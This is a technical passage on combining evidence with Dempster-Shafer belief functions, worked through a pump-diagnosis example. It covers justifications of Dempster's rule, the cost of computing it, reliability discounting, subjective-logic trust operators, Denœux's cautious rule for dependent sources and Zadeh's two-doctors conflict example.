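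At K = 1 every product falls on an empty intersection, so the rule would have to divide by zero. No other way of assigning the mass would help. Wilson (1993), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, points out that any combination that is contradictory or that a source rules out must get probability 0. At K = 1 this covers every combination, yet their probabilities must sum to 1. At least one source must be wrong, or the frame must lack the true answer. Keeping a little mass on Θ in each source prevents the division by zero but doesn't remove the disagreement.

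### Why multiply, and why rescale

Dempster first treated the sources as independent, which justifies multiplying, and then conditioned on contradictory combinations being impossible, which justifies rescaling. Wilson objects that someone who already knows that some combinations are impossible should not assume independence in the first place.

Shafer answered this kind of objection in 1981 with an imaginary game, which he explains again in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992). In a version adapted to the pump, Betty knows the fault and picks a set of answers that contains it. Sally draws a code at random from a list with known chances and sends Betty's set in that code. The team knows the list and the chances but not which code Sally drew, so it decodes the message with every code in turn. If codes with a total chance of 0.6 turn the message into "bearing" and the rest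 turn it into "bearing, shaft or motor", the team has the masses of source 1.

A second true message arrives from Jane, in a code that Sally drew separately. It decodes to "shaft" with chance 0.5 and to "bearing, shaft or motor" with chance 0.5. Since the draws were independent, the chance of each pair of codes is the product of the two codes' chances. The pair that decodes to "bearing" and "shaft" has a chance of 0.3, but Sally can't have used it, because both messages are true and these two contradict each other. The team rules out that pair and scales up the chances of the others so that they sum to 1. In this game the independence is real because Sally drew the codes separately, before the team found the contradiction.

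The game also requires that Betty and Jane choose their messages without systematic bias. Shafer shows how this condition can fail with the three prisoners puzzle. One of Art, Bob and Carl will be executed, and Art gives each a chance of 1/3. Art persuades the guard to name one of the other two who will go free, and the guard names Carl. Dempster's rule combines the three chances with a mass of 1 on {Art, Bob} and raises Art's belief that he will die to 1/2. But the guard can always name someone, so Art would arrive at 1/2 whichever name he heard. The rule fails because the guard's answer always leaves Art in the set of prisoners who might die. A diagnostic program that always rules out one fault, but never a worn bearing, would inflate belief in a worn bearing in the same way.

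In the game, the chances concern how to read the evidence, not how often each answer is true. Masses can also come directly from the frequencies of the answers, but Shafer allows at most one such source in a combination, a restriction that matters for anyone with historical records. Suppose two plants each report that 60 per cent of their badly running pumps had worn bearings, 20 per cent had misaligned shafts and 20 per cent had failing motors. Dempster's rule would combine these matching records to give 82 per cent for the bearing, whereas pooling them would leave it at 60. In *The Combination of Belief* (1992), Wilson argued more generally that belief functions with all their mass on single answers do not fit well into the theory.

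Laskey (1987), in *Belief in Belief Functions*, questions whether the coded-message game adequately justifies belief functions. She gives two examples with identical belief functions but different Bayesian probabilities. The probabilities differ because a belief function does not condition on any part of the evidence that has no stated probability. The game, for example, states no probability for Betty choosing this particular set. An analyst who can estimate that probability has a reason to use it. Shafer replies to such critics that often nobody can construct it convincingly.

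In 1991, Frans Voorbraak thought that the published requirements for using the rule were not completely clear. He gave an example in which the rule's answer seems wrong even though each source looks harmless. One source puts 0.5 on {a} and 0.5 on {b, c}, and the other puts 0.5 on {a, b} and 0.5 on {c}. The intersections are {a}, {b}, {c} and the empty set, each with a product of 0.25, so each answer gets 1/3 after rescaling. Yet both sources support b only jointly with another answer, while a and c each get 0.5 on their own from one source. If the analyst splits each mass equally within its set before multiplying, a, b and c get 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 after rescaling. Whether 1/3 is right depends on whether the evidence gives any reason to split the masses. In the coded-message game it gives none, so the rule's answer follows. If the analyst does believe in an even split, the masses on {b, c} and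 {a, b} left out something the analyst knew.

Smets wanted a justification that doesn't rely on hidden probabilities. In his axioms, new evidence moves mass from a set to its subsets. If a source is certain of B, the mass on A moves to A ∩ B, because moving it to a smaller set would commit more belief than the evidence supports. Smets also required that the order of combination not affect the result. These conditions essentially lead to the rule without rescaling, which leaves K on the empty set. *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Pichon and Denœux, 2010) derives the same version from a principle of least commitment and the requirement that a vacuous source change nothing.

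Smets then obtains Dempster's rule by conditioning, after the combination, on the frame being complete. Wilson finds this step perverse, since anyone who knows the frame is complete should use that knowledge from the start. He also considers an open frame unnecessary, since a closed frame that includes "other" can replace it.

Wilson's own justification assumes no product of masses at all. Like Dempster, he starts from hidden states with probabilities, such as "the gauge works" and "the gauge is broken", and he asks what probability a combination of states should have. Besides giving contradictory and impossible combinations a probability of 0, he makes two assumptions:

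- Removing one of a source's states and rescaling gives the same result before the combination as after it.
- If one source has two possible states, and the others are all certain and contradict neither state, then the probabilities of the two states do not change.

Wilson proved that Dempster's rule is the only one that meets all these conditions. The pump example shows what the first assumption means. Suppose the team learns that the alignment gauge was broken. If the team removes the gauge's mass on {b} before combining, the gauge becomes vacuous and the result is the combination of sources 1 and 2 alone. If the team starts from the combined table instead, it deletes the column for {b}, which leaves 0.30, 0.14 and 0.06. These rescale to 0.6, 0.28 and 0.12, the same masses that the first method gives.

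Wilson calls the first assumption attractive but strong, and says he does not know exactly when it should hold. His proof also works for narrower families of belief functions, including those that put mass on only one set besides Θ. All three sources in the pump example have that form, so the team would only have to accept the assumptions for sources of this type.

### What distinct evidence demands

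All these arguments require *distinct evidence*, meaning bodies of evidence that share no common origin. Denœux explains this as never counting an elementary item of evidence twice. He quotes Dempster, who treats non-overlapping random samples as distinct, but not the opinions of people with overlapping experience.

Daniel (2010), in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, gives a more practical example. Two military experts on the same hotel terrace try to identify an aircraft. Because they have the same view and similar training, their beliefs are highly dependent even if they never speak to each other. Daniel is willing to treat their beliefs as independent if one of them moves to a windowless radar station several kilometres away. Likewise, an X-ray and a laboratory test may be distinct, but two X-rays from the same session are not.

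Daniel also warns engineers about several sensors that measure the same characteristic of a product. He regards the resulting beliefs as fully dependent, even if the sensors don't influence one another, because each reading repeats the same argument. This is too strict if the only doubt is whether each sensor works. Two sensors that break down independently are like two witnesses with separate reliabilities, so a second working sensor reduces that doubt. It doesn't reduce a doubt that both sensors share, such as whether a high vibration reading really points to the bearing or the shaft.

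Suppose a vibration sensor works with probability 0.875, and a true high reading means a bearing or shaft fault with probability 0.8. The mass on {a, b} is then 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7. For two such sensors, Dempster's rule gives 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, which is too high because only the sensor failures are independent. The correct mass is 0.8 × (1 − 0.125²) ≈ 0.79, and adding more sensors can't raise it above 0.8.

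To find shared doubts, the team can list everything that would make each source's report worthless. The oil sample's list might include a contaminated bottle and metal left over from an earlier repair, and the gauge's might include a loose bracket or an out-of-date calibration. If an item appears on two lists, such as a technician who took both measurements on the wrong pump, the sources are not distinct. The team should then represent the shared item once and combine only the separate parts.

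Equal values in two belief functions do not indicate that their sources are dependent. Daniel imagines three people who form beliefs about the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910 from a forecast, a postcard and a press photograph respectively. All three may put the same mass on sunshine, although their evidence is distinct. He once received a review that rejected an analysis because two of its belief functions had the same values. He also asks developers to explain in the documentation why they consider their sources independent, since users cannot check a claim of independence given without reasons.

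### The cost of combining

A frame of n answers has 2^n subsets, which is 8 for the pump, about a thousand for ten answers and about a million for twenty. If two sources put mass on every subset of a twenty-answer frame, the table of intersections has about a trillion cells. Most sources put mass on far fewer sets. Combining the two tables for the pump took only ten products, and would have taken the same number on a frame of twenty answers.

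The number of sets tends to grow as more sources are added. Thirty sources with two sets each allow about a billion ways to choose one set from each. Orponen (1990), in *Dempster's Rule of Combination Is #P-Complete*, proved that combining many sources is as hard as any problem in #P, a class of problems that involve counting solutions. No known algorithm solves the hardest of these problems quickly in every case. The result applies when the number of sources can grow; with just two, the work is at most the number of sets in one source times the number in the other.

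One shortcut replaces the masses with *commonalities*. The commonality of A is the total mass on the sets that contain all of A:

Q(A) = Σ m(B), over all B ⊇ A.

Before rescaling, the combined commonality of A is Q₁(A) · Q₂(A), because B ∩ C contains A exactly when B and C both contain A, so the sum over pairs factors into a product of two sums. To recover the masses, the analyst starts with the largest set and works down, subtracting from each set's combined commonality the masses already assigned to the larger sets that contain it.

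| Set | Q, source 1 | Q, source 2 | Q, source 3 | Product | Mass before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| {b} | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| {c} | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 |
| {a, b} | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| {a, c} | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 |
| {b, c} | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Θ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The masses match the earlier table and sum to 0.7. Commonalities also make a source easy to remove, for example when an inspection finds that it was faulty. The analyst divides the combined commonalities by that source's commonalities and rescales. Denœux notes that this is possible only if the source left some mass on Θ, since otherwise some of the divisors are zero.

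*Computational Aspects of the Möbius Transform* (Kennes and Smets, 1990) gives the fastest way, within a large class of algorithms, to convert between masses and commonalities. For each answer in turn, the method takes every set that contains the answer and adds its value to the value of the same set without that answer. On a frame of ten answers, the whole calculation takes 1,024 times fewer multiplications and about 72 times fewer additions than the direct method. With twenty answers, it takes about a million times fewer multiplications and 35,000 times fewer additions.

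These figures assume that mass may lie on any subset. *Structuring Bodies of Evidence* points out that the commonality method always builds the full list of subsets, so it gains nothing when only a few of them carry mass. For the three pump reports on a frame of twenty answers, it would process about a million subsets to avoid computing ten products.

If the sources only distinguish three groups among the twenty faults, the team can combine their evidence on a frame of those three groups, which has 8 subsets. *Propagation of Belief Functions* describes this reduction for any sources that share such a grouping. *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) describes how to arrange many related questions in a Markov tree so that each combination involves only neighbouring questions.

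A team can also simplify the masses between combinations. The obvious method is to drop the smallest masses and rescale the rest, but this can permanently rule out an answer. In the three-source result, the smallest mass is the 0.086 on Θ, which is the only set with mass that includes a failing motor. Dropping it reduces the motor's plausibility to 0, and no later evidence can raise it under Dempster's rule. A safer method is to add the small masses together and assign the total to the union of their sets. Merging the two smallest masses here puts 0.286 on Θ, which keeps the motor possible but lowers belief in {a, b} from 0.914 to 0.714.

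In *Approximations for Decision Making in the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Bauer (1996) tested approximation methods on random sources with eight sets each and a frame of 32 answers. After five combinations, the exact results had about 1,600 sets on average and over 7,000 in the largest case. Dropping only about 1 per cent of the mass produced the smallest errors but still left 440 sets on average. With a limit of thirty sets, Bauer's own method did best over the first few combinations. It moves each small mass from its original set to the smallest of the retained sets that contain or overlap that set. The cautious method of merging sets into their union led to the worst decisions among the methods with similar output sizes.

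Quantum computers may offer another way to handle long lists of subsets. In *Uncertainty-aware quantum machine learning based on Dempster-Shafer theory*, Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues (2026) train circuits with one quantum bit per answer, so that the probability of each measurement outcome is the mass of one subset. They cite a method for combining such masses with resources that grow only polynomially with the number of answers. Reading out every mass could still take exponentially many measurements, but estimating the belief and plausibility of single answers takes far fewer.

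On an ordinary computer, sampling avoids listing the subsets. The program draws one set from each source, with probabilities equal to the masses, and intersects them. If the intersection is empty, it discards the draw and tries again. The share of the remaining intersections that fall inside A estimates the belief in A. With 10,000 usable draws, the estimate of 0.429 for the bearing would typically be off by about 0.005. *A Monte-Carlo Algorithm for Dempster-Shafer Belief* (Wilson, 1991) showed that the running time grows in proportion to the number of answers and the number of sources, provided that conflict stays bounded. A usable draw takes 1.4 attempts on average at K = 0.3 and 1,000 at K = 0.999.

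## Correcting for unreliable and dependent sources

Dempster's rule treats every source as fully reliable and independent of the others. Both assumptions often fail, because gauges come loose, experts make mistakes, and several reports may come from one measurement. An analyst can correct for unreliability by weakening a source's masses before combining them. If sources are dependent, the analyst usually needs a different rule or fewer sources.

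### Discounting by reliability

Shafer's 1976 book gives the standard correction. If α is the degree of belief that a source is reliable, the analyst multiplies every mass by α and adds 1 − α to the whole frame:

m′(A) = α · m(A) for every A smaller than Θ,

m′(Θ) = α · m(Θ) + 1 − α.

At α = 1 nothing changes, and at α = 0 the source becomes vacuous. The reasoning is the same as for the mechanic's report, where the 0.2 chance of unreliability went to Θ. Papers differ in how they use α. Here it is the reliability, but Denœux and others use it for the discount rate, which is 1 minus the reliability.

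The laser alignment gauge's reading gave masses of 0.5 to a misaligned shaft and 0.5 to Θ. If the team gives the gauge a reliability of only 0.6 because its bracket may be loose, the masses become 0.3 and 0.7. Combining them with the oil sample and the vibration switch then gives K = 0.18 instead of 0.30. Belief in a worn bearing rises from 0.43 to 0.51, and belief in a misaligned shaft falls from 0.29 to 0.15. Analysts also use discounting to repair extreme results such as the one in Zadeh's example.

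Discounting treats an unreliable source as uninformative, so it doesn't suit a source that is consistently wrong. If a gauge is wired backwards, so that it signals a misaligned shaft exactly when the shaft is straight, its readings are still very informative, and the team should reverse them instead of discounting them.

The order in which the team discounts and combines sources matters because a doubt shared by two sources should count only once. Suppose two sources each assign 0.6 to {a} and each has a reliability of 0.8. If they fail independently, the team should discount each source before combining them, which gives a belief of 1 − 0.52² = 0.73. If they can only fail together, the team should combine them first and discount the result once, which gives 0.8 × 0.84 = 0.67.

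### Estimating the reliability

Discounting should cover only doubts that the masses leave out, such as whether someone has moved the sensor since the test. The source's record can help set α, and *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017) mentions confusion matrices, which are error tables like the one for the sound classifier. But masses that the team derived from such a table already allow for its errors, and discounting them for the same errors would penalise the source twice.

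*A belief combination rule for a large number of sources* (2018) describes another method, which chooses the α that brings the discounted pignistic probabilities as close as possible to the known true answers. This α can differ a lot from the source's success rate. Suppose a program answers yes/no questions, always gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.9, and was right in 70 of 100 logged cases. Discounting turns a probability P into αP + (1 − α)/2. The squared error is smallest when the discounted probability is 0.7, which requires α = 0.5. Setting α to the success rate of 0.7 would give a discounted probability of 0.78, which is too high. The success rate overstates the reliability because even a useless source would be right half the time.

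Without known answers, the team can only compare the sources with one another. Both of these papers describe a method by Martin and colleagues that measures how strongly each source conflicts with the rest and gives a lower α to those that conflict more. This favors sources that agree with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. If three programs share a faulty microphone and a fourth has a good one, the method will discount the fourth.

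### Reliability that depends on the true answer

A single α can be too crude. A sensor may detect worn bearings well and miss most misaligned shafts. *Contextual discounting*, which Mercier and colleagues introduced, gives the source a separate reliability β(x) for each possible true answer x. If x is true and the source is unreliable in that case, its evidence against x should not count. The plausibility of each single answer therefore becomes

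Pl′(x) = 1 − β(x) + β(x) · Pl(x).

For each answer x in turn, the analyst takes every set that excludes x and moves a share 1 − β(x) of its mass to the set formed by adding x. Suppose the oil sample puts 0.6 on {a} and 0.4 on Θ, and its reliability is 0.5 when the shaft is at fault and 0.9 when the motor is. The 0.6 then splits into 0.27 on {a}, 0.27 on {a, b}, 0.03 on {a, c} and 0.03 on Θ, which brings the mass on Θ to 0.43. The shaft's plausibility rises from 0.40 to 0.70, but the motor's rises only to 0.46. Ordinary discounting would have raised both equally.

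*Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023) uses this method to segment medical images from several kinds of scan. The method can also assign reliabilities to groups of answers, but only if the groups don't overlap, a limitation that *Conservative, Proportional and Optimistic Contextual Discounting in the Belief Functions Theory* (2013) points out. For example, a team that knows a sensor's reliability for "bearing or shaft" and for "shaft or motor" cannot enter both figures.

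### Trust and chains of advice

In subjective logic, reliability is itself an opinion. A plant manager might hold the trust opinion (b_T, d_T, u_T) about an operator's advice, based on how often that advice was right before. If the operator's own opinion about the bearing is (b, d, u, a), Jøsang's *trust discounting* gives the manager

b′ = b_T · b,

d′ = b_T · d,

u′ = d_T + u_T + b_T · u,

with the base rate unchanged. For b_T = 0.8, the operator's (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) becomes (0.56, 0.08, 0.36). The result is the same as Shafer's discounting with α = 0.8.

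In this formula, distrust and ignorance about an adviser have the same effect, and advice from a complete stranger gets no weight. In his 2016 book, Jøsang instead multiplies by the projected probability of the trust opinion, so a stranger's advice gets half weight when the base rate is 0.5.

Advice often passes through several people. If the manager hears the operator's opinion through a supervisor, and both links have a trust of 0.8, the opinion reaches the manager as (0.45, 0.06, 0.49). With a third such link, it becomes (0.36, 0.05, 0.59). The last link requires *functional trust*, which here means trust that the operator can judge a bearing. The earlier links require *referral trust*, which is trust that someone is a good judge of advisers. A supervisor's ability to judge bearings can be much better or worse than their ability to judge advisers.

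### Scaling the evidence instead

Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, object that trust discounting multiplies opinions, while Jøsang's cumulative fusion adds up evidence, so the two operations don't fit together. Their *evidence-based subjective logic* scales the evidence. With W = 2, the operator's (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) corresponds to 7 observations for a worn bearing and 1 against. Keeping 80 per cent of each leaves 5.6 and 0.8, which convert back to about (0.667, 0.095, 0.238). In general, if the listener accepts a share g of the evidence,

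(b′, d′, u′) = (g·b, g·d, u) / (g·(b + d) + u).

The authors leave the choice of g open. It could be b_T, its square root, or the projected probability of the trust opinion.

The two methods differ most when the adviser has a lot of evidence. This table shows the observations for and against that remain at a trust of 0.8.

| Adviser's observations | After trust discounting | After scaling the evidence |
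|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1 | 3.1 and 0.4 | 5.6 and 0.8 |
| 70 and 10 | 6.2 and 0.9 | 56 and 8 |
| 700 and 100 | 6.9 and 1.0 | 560 and 80 |

Under trust discounting, the total can never exceed 8, because u′ is always at least 0.2. The trust opinion alone sets this ceiling. If it is (0.8, 0, 0.2), it rests on exactly 8 observations of the adviser, and even a million unanimous observations about the bearing leave the listener with about 8. Škorić and colleagues call this behaviour counter-intuitive. (They put the remainder at a quarter of the true figure, because of a slip in converting uncertainty into evidence.)

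They also show that the order of discounting and fusing changes the result. Bob tests whether chocolate has medicinal qualities on Monday and again on Tuesday, and forms the independent opinions (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Alice's trust in Bob is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). If she discounts each opinion and then fuses the results, she gets (0.314, 0.341, 0.345). If Bob fuses his opinions first and she discounts the result, she gets (0.227, 0.324, 0.449). The first result has less uncertainty because it counts her evidence about Bob twice. Scaling the evidence with g = 0.6 gives about (0.36, 0.51, 0.13) in either order.

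This double counting is hard to avoid in a network of people who rate one another. Standard subjective logic requires an expression for the network in which each link appears only once. Alice can meet this requirement by letting Bob fuse his opinions first. But in one of the paper's examples, advice passes from the third person to the sixth by three overlapping routes, and no such expression exists. The usual remedy is to delete a link, which loses information. Loops are worse, because substituting the opinions into one another never ends and counts the first opinion again each time around.

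In the evidence-based version, the evidence comes from the last link in a chain, and the earlier links only set weights. Sending two pieces of evidence over the same link therefore does not count the trust in that link twice. However, if two people pass on a third person's report, fusing the two versions still counts the report twice. The evidence-based version avoids this by assuming that everyone publishes their own opinions, so a program can collect each one once.

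They tested the methods on the network with overlapping routes, where the last person had 10 observations for a statement and 90 against. With one link deleted, standard subjective logic gave the equivalent of 0.03 observations for and 0.28 against, while the evidence-based version with g = b_T gave 4.2 and 37.5. When they raised the evidence against the statement to 900 observations, the standard figure against it rose only to 0.32, while the evidence-based one rose tenfold to 375. They also used records from 10,364 nodes of the file-sharing program Tribler, grouped into 200 clusters. The evidence-based calculation converged after 47 rounds, but the standard operators in the same recursive scheme had not converged after 1,000. As they acknowledge, neither test had a correct answer to compare with, so the results show that the calculation is practical but don't establish its accuracy.

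Which method is better depends on how an adviser can fail. If the operator may have examined the wrong pump, the observations could all be worthless and taking more would not help, so the ceiling in trust discounting is correct. If the operator examined the right pump but misread one gauge reading in five at random, discarding a fifth of the evidence is more reasonable. Scaling is risky when advisers may lie about how much they have seen, because someone with a weight of 0.01 who claims a million observations still contributes 10,000. Škorić and colleagues themselves warn that an opinion close to full belief can overwhelm direct evidence even when it comes through someone the listener barely trusts. They left tests against deliberate attacks for later work.

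### Tests of alternative operators

Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, started from what a discounting operator should do. They set three requirements:

- If the adviser is certain that a statement is true, the listener's opinion about the statement should equal the trust opinion.
- If the adviser's opinion is vacuous, the listener's should be too.
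- The listener's belief in the statement should never exceed the belief in the adviser.

Trust discounting fails the first requirement because it turns distrust into uncertainty rather than disbelief. Evidence scaling fails the first and third requirements. Škorić and colleagues reply that certainty means infinite evidence and that any positive share of infinite evidence is still infinite.

Cerutti and colleagues proposed four operators that meet all three requirements. The simplest, called naïve, multiplies the two beliefs and adds the adviser's disbelief at full strength. Its weakness is that an adviser who is certain a statement is false convinces the listener completely, however little the listener trusts the adviser. The other three operators treat an opinion as a point in a triangle whose corners are full belief, full disbelief and full uncertainty. They project the adviser's opinion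 into the part of the triangle where belief does not exceed b_T, and differ in how much uncertainty they add.

The test used simulated networks of 50 agents, each with a random probability of telling the truth. The agents first asked their direct contacts a question with a known answer, between 2 and 29 times, and turned the counts of true and false answers into trust opinions. An explorer then estimated the truthfulness of everyone else from the opinions that its contacts passed on. A lying agent sent a random opinion. The density of connections between agents varied across the 12,500 explorations. The two error measures were the difference between the estimated and true probabilities, and the straight-line distance between the estimated opinion and the true one, which has u = 0.

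| Discounting operator | Median probability error: new / Jøsang's | Median distance between opinions: new / Jøsang's |
|---|---|---|
| First geometric | 0.141 / 0.144 | 0.415 / 0.585 |
| Naïve | 0.156 / 0.155 | 0.454 / 0.608 |
| Second geometric | 0.143 / 0.142 | 0.457 / 0.584 |
| Third geometric | 0.163 / 0.145 | 0.607 / 0.593 |

The first geometric operator did better than Jøsang's on both measures, with median errors about 2 per cent lower on probability and 29 per cent lower on distance. The paper reports advantages of 5 and 56 per cent, but those figures compare the summed ranks of wins and losses in a statistical test.

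The improvement in distance is less impressive than it looks. Since the true opinion has no uncertainty, this measure counts all uncertainty as error, even when the explorer has little evidence and ought to be unsure, so it favours operators that add less uncertainty than Jøsang's. For decisions that depend only on the projected probability, the first two geometric operators did about as well as Jøsang's. The new discounting operators also ran with a weighted average while Jøsang's ran with cumulative fusion, so some of the difference may come from the fusion step.

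### Repeated reports and the cautious rule

Discounting does not fully correct for repeated reports. The oil report assigns a mass of 0.6 to {a}, and combining ten copies of it with Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.9999 in {a}. Discounting each copy at a reliability of 0.5 lowers its mass on {a} to 0.3, but ten copies still give a belief of 0.97.

A rule is *idempotent* if combining a belief with a copy of itself returns the same belief. Averaging is idempotent, and subjective logic offers averaging and weighted fusion for dependent sources. Denœux wanted an idempotent rule that, unlike averaging, also gives the same result however the analyst groups the sources. His *cautious rule* (2008) breaks each source's evidence into elementary pieces, each supporting one set.

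An elementary piece of evidence assigns mass 1 − w to a set A and w to Θ. The weight w is small when the evidence is strong and equals 1 when there is none. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights of pieces that support the same set, while the cautious rule takes the smallest. The oil report has w = 0.4, so under the cautious rule two or ten copies of it still give a belief of 0.6.

For a source with several masses, the weights come from the commonalities Q:

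ln w(A) = −Σ (−1)^(|B|−|A|) ln Q(B), over all B ⊇ A,

where |A| is the number of answers in A. On the pump's frame, this means that w({a, b}) = Q(Θ) / Q({a, b}) and w({a}) = Q({a, b}) · Q({a, c}) / (Q({a}) · Q(Θ)). The analyst takes the minimum weight for each set, then combines the resulting pieces with Dempster's rule.

In this example, two engineers report on the pump. Both have used the same oil sample, but the first has combined it with the vibration switch and the second with the alignment gauge. Their weights are as follows, and every set not listed has a weight of 1.

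| Set | First engineer | Second engineer | Product (Dempster's rule) | Minimum (cautious rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| {b} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {a, b} | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.72 in a worn bearing because it counts the oil sample twice. The cautious rule gives 0.43, the same belief as combining the three original reports once each. It does this without anyone having to specify which evidence the engineers share.

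Denœux derives the cautious rule from the principle of least commitment. The rule selects the least committed belief function among those whose weights are no larger than either source's.

The cautious rule ignores the weaker of any two pieces of evidence that support the same set, whether or not they overlap. If two laboratories test separate oil samples and each puts 0.6 on {a}, the rule still returns 0.6, although the second test is new evidence. Computing the weights requires dividing by commonalities, so each source must also leave some mass on Θ.

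A less obvious problem arises when a weight exceeds 1. Consider a source with 0.3 on {a, b}, 0.5 on {b, c} and 0.2 on Θ. Combining two elementary pieces of evidence for {a, b} and {b, c} would put some mass on their intersection {b}, but this source has none there. The formula compensates with w({b}) = 1.75, an excess that later evidence for {b} must first offset. A dead sensor has a weight of 1 for every set, so taking the minimum lowers w({b}) to 1, and belief in {b} jumps from 0 to 0.43 even though the sensor contributed nothing. The remedy is to leave out vacuous sources and check for weights above 1. Denœux argues that such weights are uncommon in practice. They do not occur when the sets with mass are nested, or when an expert's masses come from discounting a single statement.

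He tested the rule on simulated cases with two classes and ten measurements. He varied the correlation among nine of the measurements and kept the tenth independent. The product of weights separated the classes better when the correlation was zero, and the cautious rule separated them better when it was 0.5 or 0.9. The test measured how well each rule ranked the cases, not whether its probabilities matched the actual frequencies, so it does not show that the cautious rule removes overconfidence.

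A family of rules with a parameter s ranges from the minimum at s = 0 to the product at s = 1. At s = 0.01, two reports of 0.6 give 0.73. In the simulation, this setting performed between the minimum and the product at every level of correlation. A team with enough labelled cases could fit s to its own sources, but the rule is not idempotent for any s above 0, so enough copies of the same report will again push the belief towards 1.

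### Removing evidence that two sources share

If the team knows exactly what two sources have in common, it can subtract the shared part and keep the rest at full strength. Jøsang (2007), in *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs*, defines this operation for opinions. To remove opinion B from a fused opinion C, the analyst computes

b = (b_C · u_B − b_B · u_C) / (u_B − u_C + u_B · u_C),

u = u_B · u_C / (u_B − u_C + u_B · u_C).

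This subtracts the evidence counts. Suppose an engineer's opinion (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) rests on 15 observations for a worn bearing and 3 against, including 7 for and 1 against from the operator. If the operator also reports directly to the team, the team should first remove the operator's observations from the engineer's opinion. That leaves 8 for and 2 against, which gives (0.667, 0.167, 0.167). If the subtraction gives a negative mass, the fused opinion cannot have contained the evidence in the form the team assumed.

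### Finding shared origins

Most teams do not know in advance what their sources share. They cannot use the conflict K to detect this dependence, because copies of a report that supports one set agree perfectly and give K = 0. Daniel warns against using Dempster's rule on highly dependent sources even when they do not conflict.

A team can find some shared origins by tracing each report back to its first observation. If outputs that seem separate may depend on the same upstream sensor, the team can inject a test signal or unplug the sensor and see which outputs change. For a rumour, it can ask each person whether they saw the event or only heard about it. Identical mistakes are a better clue to a shared origin than identical conclusions. Five people who all say that pump 7 is grinding may each have heard the pump themselves, but if all five also give the same wrong serial number, they have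 probably read the same message.

Two classifiers with different designs can still share errors because they were trained on the same recordings. If someone labelled a batch of shaft faults as bearing faults, both classifiers may repeat the mistake. Testing them on labelled cases not used to train either one can reveal shared errors. Suppose each classifier is wrong in 40 of 200 such cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 8 of the same cases, so 30 shared errors would show that they are not independent sources.

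The team should make this comparison separately for each true fault, to see whether the sensors' errors still coincide once that fault is known. Škorić and colleagues define two observations as independent when one does not change the probability of the other, but under that definition two good sensors on the same pump would count as dependent just because both respond to the pump's condition.

Held-out cases can also show whether dependent sources have made the fused result overconfident. For example, a source with a mass of 0.6 on its answer and a base rate of 0.5 has a projected probability of 0.8. Suppose it is right in 80 per cent of cases. Combining ten copies of it with Dempster's rule raises the projected probability above 0.9999, but the answer is still right only 80 per cent of the time. To check for this, the team can group the held-out cases by fused probability and compare each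 group's average probability with its share of correct answers. It can also add the sources one at a time. If confidence keeps rising while accuracy stays flat, the later sources are mostly repeating the earlier ones.

The held-out cases must not share the sources' origin either. If the training and test recordings come from the same plant, a microphone fault there affects both, and the fused result looks better than it is. Holding out whole plants gives a fairer test than holding out random recordings. Once the team has found a group of dependent sources, it can combine them with the cautious rule or keep only the best one. It can then use Dempster's rule to combine the result with sources that have separate origins.

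## When sources conflict

Two generally reliable sources with separate evidence can still contradict each other about a particular case. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory products, whose total mass is K, and rescales the rest. This changes little when K is small. When K is close to 1, the result depends entirely on the small share of mass that remains, and researchers have argued since 1979 about whether to trust that result.

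### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known example comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic. Two doctors examine a patient and agree that the illness is meningitis (M), concussion (C) or a brain tumour (T). The first doctor puts 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a tumour. The second puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour.

| | Second doctor: {C}, 0.99 | Second doctor: {T}, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
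| **First doctor: {M}, 0.99** | ∅, 0.9801 | ∅, 0.0099 |
| **First doctor: {T}, 0.01** | ∅, 0.0099 | {T}, 0.0001 |

Only one cell contains a disease that both doctors consider possible, so K = 0.9999 and the tumour's mass is 0.0001 / 0.0001 = 1. The rule assigns certainty to the one disease that both doctors thought very unlikely. The tumour's mass would still be 1 if each doctor had given it any other positive mass instead of 0.01, even one in a million.

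Zadeh blamed the rescaling. In a 1984 review of Shafer's book in *AI Magazine*, he compared rescaling to a minister asking experts where a foreign submarine is and then leaving out those who think there is no submarine. Suppose eight of ten experts think there is none, and the other two place it near the same harbour. If the minister drops the eight, the share of experts who place it there rises from 0.2 to 1.

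*A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) recasts the theory as a way of querying database tables whose entries can be sets. Zadeh used this model to conjecture that some bodies of evidence cannot be combined at all. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 2013), a 1980s paper reposted in 2013, offers a different database model, in which masses are conditional distributions, and argues that the conjecture does not restrict Dempster's rule in that model.

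Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the surprising result comes from how Zadeh modelled the situation, according to the R Project's documentation for dst, a software package for belief functions. The first doctor's masses give concussion a plausibility of 0, which means it is impossible, and the second doctor's masses do the same for meningitis. If both doctors are right about what they ruled out, only a tumour remains, however unlikely it seemed. Shafer's coded-message game leads to the same answer, because both messages are true and the only pair of codes that doesn't produce a contradiction decodes to "tumour" twice. Jøsang thinks the example calls for a different fusion operator.

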